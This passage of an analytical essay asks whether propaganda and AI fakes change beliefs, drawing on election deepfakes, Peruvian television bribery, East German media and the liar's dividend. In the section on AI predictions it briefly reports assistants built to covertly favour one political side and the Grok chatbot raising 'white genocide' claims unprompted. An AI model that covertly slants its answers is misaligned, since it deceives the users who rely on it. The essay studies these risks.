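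They also doubt that better fakes would make much difference, because Photoshop has long made convincing ones possible and AI can help honest journalists too. Reliable news is so much more common that, for misinformation to overtake it, they estimate AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. AI also lowers the cost of writing personalized messages, but not the cost of getting them to the people they are written for.

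The weak point in this view is its assumption that demand for misinformation stays constant. Simon, Altay and Mercier list distrust of institutions among the reasons people seek out misinformation. If years of propaganda increase that distrust, they can also increase the demand for misinformation.

The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, were an early test of the argument. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less than politicians' willingness to lie. A researcher quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* said that AI didn't drive two of the biggest false stories in the final weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

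In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One group that tracked false claims about the US election found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

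The best-known deceptive case was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have recorded it too. Their argument is convincing for a single recording played to everyone, but less so for a campaign with 10,000 different recordings, which at $200 each would cost $2 million without AI.

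The database also has gaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and a fake that nobody detected can't appear in it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes their explanation. It finds that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious or flattering because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, part of the restraint in 2024 came from fear, and might not last where that fear is weaker.

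Chatbots are harder to fit into the argument. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that AI systems might befriend people to mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Two years later Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with language models do change opinions, for instance about conspiracy theories and vaccines. They stress that researchers paid the participants, and that the models seem to persuade mainly with facts. But many people now ask chatbots questions without being paid, so a biased chatbot wouldn't have to compete for their attention as a false news story does.

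### Replies to the sceptics

Most of this evidence comes from rich democracies where rival parties and news outlets compete. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this, and Kapoor and Narayanan think their analysis applies best to close races between parties with similar resources. People can follow their own tastes only if they have a choice of sources. Voters who hear one side all day in a country that jails the other side are in a very different position from the voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments.

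Small effects can also decide close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A campaign that persuaded one in every 800 people it contacted would have needed to contact about 430,000 to gain that many votes. But in a race that close, almost anything could have decided the result, including the weather, and the other side was contacting voters too. Campaigns can also use early experiments to find persuadable voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that Working America did this and, in one state, gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have with ordinary targeting. This worked only in some elections and took a lot of money and skill, but AI could make such testing cheaper.

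The reply I find hardest to dismiss on the sceptics' own evidence concerns people at the extremes.

A small group of people consumes most misinformation, which is reassuring about elections but much less so about violence. In 2016 a false story spread online that leading Democrats were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. Mercier notes that most believers did little beyond leaving the restaurant bad reviews. But one man drove there from North Carolina and fired a rifle inside, though he hurt nobody. A survey of 600 voters would almost certainly miss someone like him, and there could be a few such people even if the average effect were zero. A sceptic can answer that he went looking for the story and might have found another one. Opinion surveys can't settle that, so the evidence has to come from records of violence.

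## The view that control of the medium decides

Some writers think a medium helps whoever controls it, and that propaganda becomes dangerous when one side can keep the other off the air. German radio mostly kept the Nazis out until January 1933 and broadcast for them afterwards. These writers think American campaigns persuade so few voters because voters can hear both parties, ignore both or watch something else. On this view, the age of the medium matters much less than who controls it, so an old medium that one side controls would be more dangerous than a new one that everybody can use.

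### What a monopoly adds

In a contested election, a voter who hears a false claim about a candidate will often hear the candidate deny it. If one side controls every station, nobody broadcasts the denial. That side can also withhold reports entirely, and people can't check a report they never hear, however good they are at checking messages. Much of a monopolist's power is therefore the power to censor, which Lippmann thought was necessary for propaganda.

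Propaganda also becomes harder to avoid when every channel carries the government's news. Many voters in Erie County missed the campaign's radio talks, but people whose government controls every channel can escape its news only by giving up other programs too, such as football, or by turning to a source the government dislikes. The Soviet government jammed foreign stations and set criminal penalties for spreading what they reported, according to the Hoover Institution's *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007).

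A controlled medium can influence even people who don't believe it. If every channel praises the president and none mentions the opposition, viewers learn that the government is strong enough to arrange this and that its critics can expect trouble. They may keep quiet without changing their minds. This is a coordination effect, in which a message changes what people do by showing them what others will do or what will go unpunished. Someone who would join a protest of 100,000 people but not one of ten needs to know what everyone else is planning, and a government that controls the media can make that very hard to find out.

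### Montesinos and Peruvian television

Peru has unusually good records of what control of a medium was worth to a government. Alberto Fujimori became president in 1990, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran much of the state in his name. The country kept its elections, courts, opposition parties and private media, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them. He demanded receipts and filmed himself handing over the cash, so that anyone who turned on him would also ruin themselves. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

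| Who took the bribes | Approximate monthly total | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $250,000 (a rough estimate) | Three of the five Supreme Court judges |
| Television channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

Montesinos paid a typical television owner about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. McMillan and Zoido think this was partly because the owners had more bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos could choose whom to bribe among the other 69 members, and he paid 12 of them to switch sides. But he needed every television channel, because a single hostile one could broadcast what the others were hiding, so each owner could hold out for more.

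The other reason they give is that television reached the people who could bring the government down. About 95 percent of households in Lima had a set. Montesinos left the respected newspaper *El Comercio* alone and said he didn't care about its print run of 80,000. He worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

Channel 2 agreed, for $500,000 a month, to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and to show nothing about any candidate without his written approval. Its previous main owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997, under Ivcher, the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel, and a judge handed control to shareholders friendlier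 to the government. Other owners could see that they might lose their channels too if they refused to cooperate.

McMillan and Zoido put their argument in a simple formula. V(M, J) is the value of Montesinos's position to him, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. They argue that:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media was useful on its own, and more useful when combined with control of the judges. Without the media, control of the judges was useless, because television stations could tell the public what the judges were doing.

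Montesinos had not bought Channel N, a cable news channel that belonged to *El Comercio* and had only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen got hold of a tape that his bookkeeper had taken from his office. The tape showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The channels he had bought then broadcast it too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

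The bribes show what Montesinos thought television was worth, and propagandists often overrate their tools. His receipts are still better evidence than Goebbels's speeches, because he was paying in secret and had no reason to pay more than he had to. The prices also partly reflect how much richer television owners were than judges. The records don't show that friendly coverage won votes, and the result of the 2000 election can't show whether it did, because the election was widely thought to be rigged.

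The case is stronger evidence for the value of keeping damaging news off the air, though how much harm such news could do also depended on circumstances. Peru's economy was weak by 2000, and the disputed election had already set off street protests. In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to manipulate the vote. Thousands demonstrated, but Kuchma stayed in power.

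### Wu's cycle

Montesinos had to pay for his control, but the American law professor Tim Wu argues that open media tend to close even without such payments. His book *The Master Switch* (2010) describes how information industries move from "somebody's hobby to somebody's industry", until one company or a small group controls what had been open to all. Later a new invention or the government breaks up the monopoly, and the cycle starts again.

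Early American radio is one of his main examples. In the 1920s equipment was cheap, and clubs, churches and schools ran their own stations. Federal regulators then gave the bigger stations better frequencies and left many small ones to share a single wavelength for limited hours. National networks such as NBC followed, with professional actors and better programmes. By 1934 Congress had sided with the networks and their advertising over educational, labour and religious broadcasters, as Macmillan's *The Radio Act of 1927* recounts.

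Listeners mostly welcomed the change. In a talk summarised in Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires*, Wu said that these industries close when people get tired of amateurs and someone offers them a product that is more reliable and more fun, not through "some kind of authoritarian takeover". The danger comes later, when companies that both carry and create content can end up as private censors. Wu gave this warning in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Tim Wu's The Master Switch*, and proposed keeping the two businesses apart.

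In *The Manichean World of Tim Wu* (The American Prospect, 2011), the sociologist Paul Starr rejects most of this history. He objects that Wu never explains what drives the cycle and takes his cases from one country in one century. Starr also doubts that monopolies necessarily restrict speech, and thinks the rules matter more than the number of owners. The early US Post Office was a monopoly, but Congress had it carry newspapers at subsidised rates whatever their politics. The Bell telephone monopoly had to treat all callers alike.

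Concentrated ownership can exist without one-sided control. A few networks dominated American radio in 1940, and both Roosevelt and Willkie spoke on them. But concentration makes one-sided control much easier. Montesinos said he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, which he could hardly have done with the owners of several hundred stations.

### Do captive audiences stop believing?

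The main objection to this view is that people who hear only one side may learn to discount it. Communist governments controlled their media for decades, and many of their citizens looked for other sources. In a study published by the Hoover Institution (2007), R. Eugene Parta estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio in a typical week between 1978 and 1990, often to check the official news. Communist Party members listened about as much as everyone else.

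Parta's figures come from Radio Liberty's own research unit, which had an interest in finding listeners and could interview only Soviet citizens travelling abroad, but Soviet sociologists got a similar result at home. The Hoover Institution's *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute* (2007) describes their survey of 6,365 people in six cities around 1980, which found that 27 percent listened weekly. About 37 percent trusted Western radio at least partly and 32 percent did not, although admitting such trust to a Soviet interviewer took some courage. Distrust of the official media was also limited. One American researcher estimated in 1975 that 20 to 30 percent of the population, perhaps more, doubted all Soviet sources.

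About 85 percent of East German viewers could watch West German television. *The role of external broadcasting in a closed political system* (Meyen and Scheu, 2011) draws on interviews with 101 former East Germans, none of whom said they had trusted the state media. People who worked in factories and trades knew that reports about the economy were too rosy. But the interviews took place more than ten years after the regime fell, when few people would have wanted to admit that they had believed its media.

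A natural experiment in East Germany tests this view more directly. Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the district around Dresden, where 64 percent of people in one survey never watched it, compared with 2 percent in other districts. If a television monopoly wins people over, the Dresdeners should have been more loyal than other East Germans. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found the opposite in a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly young, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. After correcting for differences in viewing, as the persuasion rate does, they estimated that watching Western television raised support for the regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

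This is probably because people watched it for fun. Viewers were also happier with how they could spend their free time, which made life under the regime easier to bear. The finding depends on Dresden being otherwise like the other districts, but it did resemble them in housing, jobs, crime and voting in 1946.

Defenders of the control view can reply that none of these audiences was fully captive. Western radio reached all of East Germany, including Dresden. Western broadcasts also seem to have helped people see through the state's news. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (American Journal of Political Science, 2019), Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula matched 17,551 viewers' ratings of East German state media with what West German news was reporting in 1989. People who could watch the Western version strongly disapproved of blatant censorship. Parta also credits Western radio with forcing Soviet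 journalists, in many cases, to stay closer to the facts.

Frightened people can also believe media they usually distrust. Soviet media presented Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, as a threat to the country, and Western radio had trouble countering that message.

The other reply is that a government can survive without being believed. East Germany lasted for 40 years with news that many people laughed at. Its citizens could not easily tell how many others were ready to act, and state television did not tell them. But they also feared the secret police and Soviet tanks, so control of the media can't fully explain why the regime lasted. It is also not clear that breaking that control helped bring the regime down. Kern compared East German counties with and without Western television and found no sign that it had helped to spur the 1989 revolution, according to The Monkey Cage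 (2011), a political science blog. The communist cases suggest that a media monopoly is better at hiding information than at making people believe what it tells them.

### What the view predicts for AI

If control of the medium decides how well propaganda works, then cheap fakes and large numbers of invented accounts are a smaller worry than control of AI assistants. Propagandists on every side can buy the same tools, and they all have to compete for attention. The few companies that run popular assistants are in a much stronger position, because people bring their questions to those assistants. A company can alter millions of answers at once by changing its assistant's instructions. Researchers have built assistants that covertly favour one side. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

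A government wouldn't need to build an assistant to get this power. Montesinos left most television in private hands and pressured the owners, and a government could do the same to a handful of AI companies. Wu's history suggests that users might not resist, since they would have chosen the assistant because it was useful. His later book argues that the internet promised democracy but helped autocracy spread, according to Columbia News' *The Age of Extraction*.

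Starr's remedy, good rules, is harder to apply to AI assistants. A telephone company only carries messages, so a regulator can order it to treat them all alike. An assistant writes its own answers, so someone would have to decide what a fair answer is.

For now, several companies offer competing assistants, and people can run some models on their own computers, so control is much less concentrated than it was in East German television news. China is closer to the dangerous case, because its government blocks the main American assistants and vets domestic ones before their release. The prediction is therefore about what could happen if the choice of assistants narrowed or one government gained control of most of them.

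Users might also find it harder to discount a slanted assistant than East Germans did the evening news. East Germans all saw the same broadcast and could complain about it at work the next day. An assistant could be right about recipes and tax forms and slanted on only a few political questions, and each user would see only their own answers. A journalist could still ask several assistants the same question and publish the differences, much as Channel N aired what the other channels wouldn't.

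But people who discover that one source has misled them don't always trust a better one instead. Almost all the East Germans Meyen and Scheu interviewed also doubted West German news and looked for the truth "somewhere in between", although only West German journalists were free to report what they found.

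## The view that the main damage is to belief in true reports

Some writers think propaganda does the most harm by making people doubt honest sources too, as many East Germans did. This distrust can outlast the lie that caused it and lead people to dismiss true reports, including warnings and evidence of crimes. Propaganda could then do great damage even if it rarely changed anyone's vote.

Doubt is sometimes justified, as when people learn to trust a lying government less. But it does harm when people doubt true reports about as much as false ones, or use doubt as an excuse to ignore what they would rather not know.

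### The corpse factory

The standard example is the First World War story that Germany processed the bodies of its own soldiers. The German army sent dead horses and other animals to plants that turned them into fat and fertiliser, and people in the occupied territories, who had not seen this system before, were suspicious of it. The British blockade had left Germany short of fat, and by 1915 people in Britain were repeating a rumour that the Germans extracted glycerine, an ingredient of explosives, from their dead soldiers. According to *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013), British propagandists turned such rumours into a story that they spread in China and Australasia around the beginning of March 1917.

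On 10 April 1917 a Berlin newspaper printed a few lines by a war correspondent who had passed a foul-smelling "Kadaververwertungsanstalt". Meanwhile, the Belgian exile press was describing a factory that boiled down dead German soldiers. A week later Lord Northcliffe's two London papers, *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, combined the two reports and translated the German name as "Corpse Utilization Establishment", although "Kadaver" normally means an animal's carcass. The Reuters news agency, whose general manager also held a senior post in British propaganda, sent the story around the world the same day.

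Some readers wrote to *The Times* to question the translation, and the *New York Times* suggested that the German report might be an April Fools' joke. No eyewitness ever came forward. In the House of Commons a minister, Lord Robert Cecil, said he knew only what the newspapers had printed, but that given Germany's other actions there was "nothing incredible" in the charge. The government could therefore benefit from the story without vouching for it.

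In October 1925 John Charteris, a wartime head of British army intelligence, gave a talk at a New York club. A cabled report in the New Zealand press, *Gruesome War Story*, quotes him as saying he had invented the tale for Chinese readers by switching the captions of two photographs, one of which showed a train of dead horses. Charteris denied this when he got home. According to Hansard (1925), the official record of Parliament, the war secretary told the Commons in November that German dictionaries had supported reading "Kadaver" as a human body, and that the War Office had apparently seen no reason to disbelieve the story. On 2 December the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, accepted the German government's statement that the story had never had any foundation. Neander calls this a formal apology, but in the answer recorded in Hansard, Chamberlain neither apologises nor says who was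 responsible.

*The corpse factory and the birth of fake news* recounts that Hugh Pollard, an officer in a British propaganda department, also took credit for the story, boasting to a cousin that his department had launched it. But the rumour was going around in 1915, so neither his account nor Charteris's can explain where it came from. The historian Adrian Gregory argues that most atrocity stories began as rumours and then reached the newspapers, and that the public misled the press more often than the reverse. Neander instead describes a feedback loop in which print made a rumour respectable, readers repeated it and wrote letters about it, and editors then had more to print. His account fits this case better, because the story stayed a rumour until well-known newspapers presented it as fact.

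### Early reports of the Holocaust

In the 1930s the Nazis used the corpse factory story as proof that the British lied about Germany. The more serious charge is that the story made people doubt reports of the Holocaust.

In September 1942 the Polish embassy in Washington received a telegram from Recha Sternbuch, who represented a Jewish rescue organisation in Switzerland. She reported that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from Warsaw and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The mass murder was real, but the report of soap factories was false, and anyone who remembered the corpse factory story of 1917 would have recognised it. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote in August 1943 that reports from Poland reminded him of that story, "a grotesque lie". By then he had heard about the killings from Jan Karski, a Polish underground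 liaison officer who had come to London, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *British Doubt Reports of Mass Murder of Polish Jews*. Even in September 1944, after the liberation of the Majdanek camp, the American magazine *The Christian Century* found the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked".

Neander has no doubt that the soap claim undermined the reports and delayed action that might have saved many lives. The documents he quotes are good evidence that people thought of the hoax, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have believed the reports or acted on them. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, also thought of the corpse factory when he saw Sternbuch's telegram, but he wrote in his diary that the new horror was "a good deal more likely to be true".

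In early 1943 Gallup asked Americans whether reports that two million Jews had been killed were true or just a rumour. Jewish Virtual Library's *We Will Never Die Pageant* reports that 47 percent said they were true, 29 percent called them a rumour and 24 percent had no opinion. By December 1944 about three in four believed the reports of mass murder, though they underestimated the number of victims (Gallup, 1944, *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans*). Disbelief was widespread but shrank within two years, and the figures don't show how many of the doubters had the corpse factory in mind.

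The historian Wallis (2010) notes in *The Vagaries of British Compassion* that in the 1930s, after the corpse factory hoax was exposed, the British public believed reports of atrocities in Abyssinia, Spain and China and protested about them. If the hoax had taught people to dismiss atrocity stories in general, they should have dismissed these too. Wallis concludes that Britons understood what was happening to the Jews but felt less compassion for them than for other foreign victims. The comparison with these earlier reports is imperfect, because the hoax was about Germans in particular, and reporters could visit the ruins of Guernica but not a working death camp. The politician Harold Nicolson thought at the time that the scale of the killing made people sceptical.

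Michael Fleming, another historian, puts more weight on censorship. In The Jewish Chronicle he cites a 1941 Ministry of Information planning document that advised using atrocity news sparingly and leaving out Jews. Between November 1942 and June 1944, 45 reports of German actions against Jews at Auschwitz reached the West, but Britain's national newspapers did not report the systematic murder there, so most readers had no chance to disbelieve it. Officials feared that such news would increase antisemitism at home and lead to demands for rescue that would take resources from the war.

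The hoax probably gave some officials a reason for doubt and others an excuse, but it can't explain much of the inaction. Even after the British government publicly confirmed on 17 December 1942 that the Germans were exterminating the Jews, it did very little to rescue them.

### Arendt and the firehose of falsehood

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, was more concerned with governments that lie all the time than with single lies like the corpse factory. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she described a public ready to believe everything and nothing at once. She explained why most clearly in a 1974 interview. A lying government has to keep changing its lies as its needs change, so its citizens hear a long series of contradictory stories until "nobody believes anything any longer". People in that state can't make up their minds or judge what their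 rulers do, so their rulers can treat them as they please.

The last step in Arendt's argument, from doubt to helplessness, is the weakest. Many Soviet citizens who doubted the official news checked it against a Western station, so distrust made them look harder for the truth. Doubt leaves people helpless only if they also distrust every alternative. Arendt was also reasoning from Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, where people had good reason to keep quiet whatever they believed.

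Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, written for the research organisation RAND, describe a modern version of constant lying. They list four features of Russian propaganda since about 2008:

- It uses many channels and produces a great deal of material.
- It is fast, continuous and repetitive.
- It has no commitment to the truth.
- It has no commitment to consistency.

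After a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and media blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and later a Ukrainian missile. These accounts contradict each other, which older advice on propaganda would treat as a mistake.

Paul and Matthews draw on psychology research to explain why the method might work anyway. People find a claim more convincing when it seems to come from several sources. Repetition makes a claim familiar, and people tend to mistake familiarity for truth. A propagandist who doesn't check facts can publish first, and first impressions are hard to correct. Large volumes of material can also crowd out other messages. The Chinese government attempts roughly this with online posts that change the subject.

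Most of these mechanisms explain why people would believe falsehoods. Only the crowding out, and the confusion that comes with it, would stop them believing the truth, so the firehose model supports Arendt less than people often assume. Paul and Matthews also inferred the effects of a whole country's propaganda from psychological research, mostly about single messages. They did not compare people exposed to the firehose with similar people who were not.

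### The liar's dividend

Distrust can be useful to people who have something to hide. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake, once people know that fakes are common. A politician caught on tape can cast doubt on the recording just by mentioning that deepfakes exist.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about one of four real scandals involving American politicians. Some then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. Some of these responses appealed to general uncertainty, along the lines of "there is so much false information that nobody can know what's true". Others tried to rally supporters by accusing opponents of a smear. For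 comparison, other participants saw an apology or no response. All participants then said how much they supported the politician.

Both kinds of false denial raised support, and both did better than silence or an apology. EGAP's policy brief *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* notes that they worked even on voters from the other party. In a further experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

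The denials worked when people read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they watched a video of it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider the video results inconclusive. Appeals to uncertainty helped the politician no more than silence did, but the three researchers see some signs that rallying supporters helped. About 11,800 participants got the text version and only about 3,500 got a video, so a small effect would have been harder to detect with video. The experiments were also run before 2024, when few people had seen an AI video they couldn't tell from a real one, so video may now offer less protection against such denials.

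Schiff and colleagues found no fall in general trust in the media. A politician can apparently persuade people that one story is false without making them doubt the rest. That makes it harder to hold politicians to account, but it is less serious than a public that believes nothing. However, participants saw only one or two denials, while Arendt was writing about years of them.

### AI fakes and warnings about them

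In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues report an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. They showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche*, fell by 0.1.

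But these readers' daily visits to the paper's website and app then rose by 2.5 percent, and after five months they were slightly more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues argue that a careful source is worth more to readers when fakes are common, even if they trust it a little less. The participants already had a serious newspaper to turn to. People who follow the news only through social media might respond differently.

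The experiment demonstrated fakes to the German readers without trying to deceive them, so it measured the effect of a warning at least as much as the effect of the fakes. Other studies suggest that warnings cause some of the damage. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warned participants were no better at spotting manipulated videos but were more likely to think that real ones were fake. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

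Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common false stories are. Suppose a reader believes 80 percent of true stories and 30 percent of false ones, and a warning lowers both figures by ten points. If half of the stories are false, the reader judges 75 out of 100 correctly both before and after the warning. If only ten in 100 are false, correct judgements fall from 79 to 71. Most people see far more true news than false, as Simon and Altay point out, so a warning that makes people doubt everything equally will usually leave them worse informed.

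### The US-Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. The photograph was real, as *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts, but bereaved families had to prove that their children were dead.

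People also mistook fakes for real footage. In September a video went around online that appeared to show an American aircraft carrier on fire after an Iranian missile strike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found that it was AI-generated and had been online since at least March. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) reported that a compilation of supposed US strikes on Iran mixed fake clips with old, real footage from Lebanon and Gaza that would have misled people without any AI.

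Alimardani and Rigot trace much of the disbelief to decades of lying by the Iranian state. During the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that the government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths until they saw the results. Many also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or inaccurate. AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside the official ones. Anyone who ignored a real warning might have stayed in a building that was about to be bombed.

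This is close to what Arendt described, but AI was a late addition to it. Alimardani and Rigot describe cases and don't estimate how many people doubted real images, or how many would have if image generators didn't exist. The accounts that rejected the Minab photograph belonged to opponents of the government whose minister had posted it. In 2010, they might have called it staged. AI gave them a more plausible accusation, which anybody can make in seconds but investigators need much longer to disprove.

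People with no connection to a government can also be disbelieved. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation, and he spent hours defending himself as a real person. They cited the garbled English on his blanket, which is a common fault in cheap textiles.

### Trust was falling before generative AI

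In 1976, 72 percent of Americans told Gallup that they trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount. By September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 34 percent, so generative AI did not cause the fall. Politicians had been calling accurate reports "fake news" for years, and Americans had come to trust different news outlets depending on their party.

The figure then fell to 28 percent in 2025, a faster decline than the long-run average. But it had already dropped to 32 percent in 2016 and recovered to 45 percent two years later, so a few points over three years may not mean much. Other countries show no general collapse either. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed nearly 50 countries and territories and found that an average of 40 percent of people trusted most news in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while AI-generated images were becoming common.

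Trust in "the news" may be too broad a measure to detect the harm. People can distrust journalists for years and still believe a particular report, as nearly everyone did when Queen Elizabeth died, or trust a newspaper but refuse to believe one photograph in it. Researchers could get a better measure by showing people true reports of the kind someone wants to deny, such as pictures of a bombed school, and recording each year how many believe them.

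## Did film and radio propaganda change opinions and votes?

Nobody kept regular records of public belief while film and radio were new. For the most famous propaganda films, historians have ticket sales, diaries and informers' reports, which give a good idea of who came but a much weaker one of whether the films changed anyone's opinions. The evidence on radio is better because uneven reception created natural experiments, in which researchers can compare similar places with and without a signal.

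### From *The Battle of the Somme* to *Jud Süß*

In August 1916 British cinemas began showing *The Battle of the Somme*, a silent documentary about an offensive that was still going on. They sold an estimated 20 million tickets in about six weeks, in a country of some 45 million people. The film showed dead and wounded British soldiers, though the cameramen had staged its best-known scene, in which men climb out of a trench and some of them fall. Frances Stevenson, the secretary of the war minister David Lloyd George, had lost a brother in France and wrote in her diary that she now knew what he had been through. The Dean of Durham protested that such deaths should not be entertainment. The film moved people, but most of them probably supported the war already, and nobody recorded whether it made them support it more. Interest in such films had faded by 1917, when a third long battle film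 drew much smaller crowds.

During the civil war that followed the Russian Revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks sent brightly painted "agitational trains" to the front and the countryside. Each train carried speakers, a printing press, a library and a projector, and its crew showed short, simple films, often to peasants who had never seen one. Officials counted the meetings and the crowds, but many people must have come for the novelty. The modernist paintings on the early carriages reportedly baffled peasants, so later painters used plainer pictures. Some trains also had an office where local people could complain about officials, which may have won as much goodwill as the films. Any goodwill the trains won did not prevent peasants in several regions from revolting in 1920 and 1921 against the government's seizures of grain.

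Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* (1935) shows the Nazi party's 1934 Nuremberg rally. It won prizes in Germany, Venice and Paris, and its reputation rests largely on its camerawork. It drew crowds in the big cities, but by then the Nazis had banned all other parties, and Germans could not safely say what they thought of it. Goebbels generally preferred entertainment films that worked the politics into the story.

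*Jud Süß* (1940) followed that approach. Veit Harlan's historical drama made a villain of an eighteenth-century Jewish financier, and about 20 million people saw it. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered his men and the police to watch it. SS informers reported that some viewers in Berlin shouted for the expulsion of the last Jews from Germany. Later that year cinemas showed *The Eternal Jew*, which presented the same hatred in the form of a documentary. It did badly, and the informers quoted people who said that *Jud Süß* had been enough for them. The informers had little reason to invent a failure, so this report is more believable than their reports of success. The drama evidently drew larger audiences. But Germans had already lived through seven years of official antisemitism, and the people who shouted in Berlin might have said the same things before seeing the film.

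*Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933) reports an experiment in which children watched *Four Sons*, a sympathetic drama about a German family in the First World War. The children marked the statements about Germans that they agreed with. Each statement had a value, from about 0 for the most favourable to about 11 for the most hostile. After the film the average score fell from 5.66 to 5.28, a small shift in favour of Germans. In 1940 a writer in the British *Documentary News Letter* noted that people assumed film had an immense effect on adults, but that "no scientific evidence on this subject exists".

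### The US Army's film experiments

The Hollywood director Frank Capra made seven films for the US Army, called *Why We Fight*, to explain the war to soldiers, as Cardwell recounts in *Film and Motivation* (1991). Capra used parts of *Triumph of the Will* to show Americans the enemy they faced, so the same footage served as propaganda for both sides.

*Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) describes how army psychologists tested the first four films. Some units saw a film and others did not, and men in both groups answered anonymous questionnaires. The men didn't know they were part of an experiment, which made them less likely to give the answers the army wanted.

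The films taught the men a lot. Of those who had seen *The Battle of Britain*, 78 percent knew that the Royal Air Force had protected its planes on the ground by scattering them around the edges of airfields, compared with 21 percent of the other men. The effects on opinions about the war were smaller. The effects on motivation, including willingness to fight, were slight or absent, according to a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in 1949. The psychologists found the same pattern for every film they tested in the series.

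The army had assumed that men who understood the war would be more eager to fight it. The experiments are strong evidence against that assumption, at least for a single film of about an hour. But like the later canvassing experiments, they measured only the effect of one more message. Even the men who hadn't seen the film had read newspapers, heard speeches and gone through training.

The psychologists questioned some men a few days after they saw one of the films and others about two months after. The men forgot many of the facts, but some of the changes in opinion lasted, and a few were larger after two months than at first. Hovland and colleagues suggested that some men had at first discounted a claim because it came from an army film, and later remembered the claim but forgot where they had heard it. If so, distrust of a source protects people only as long as they connect the source with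 the claim. Later researchers have found this "sleeper effect" hard to reproduce except under particular conditions, but a study that measures opinions only once could miss it.

### German radio before and after Hitler became chancellor

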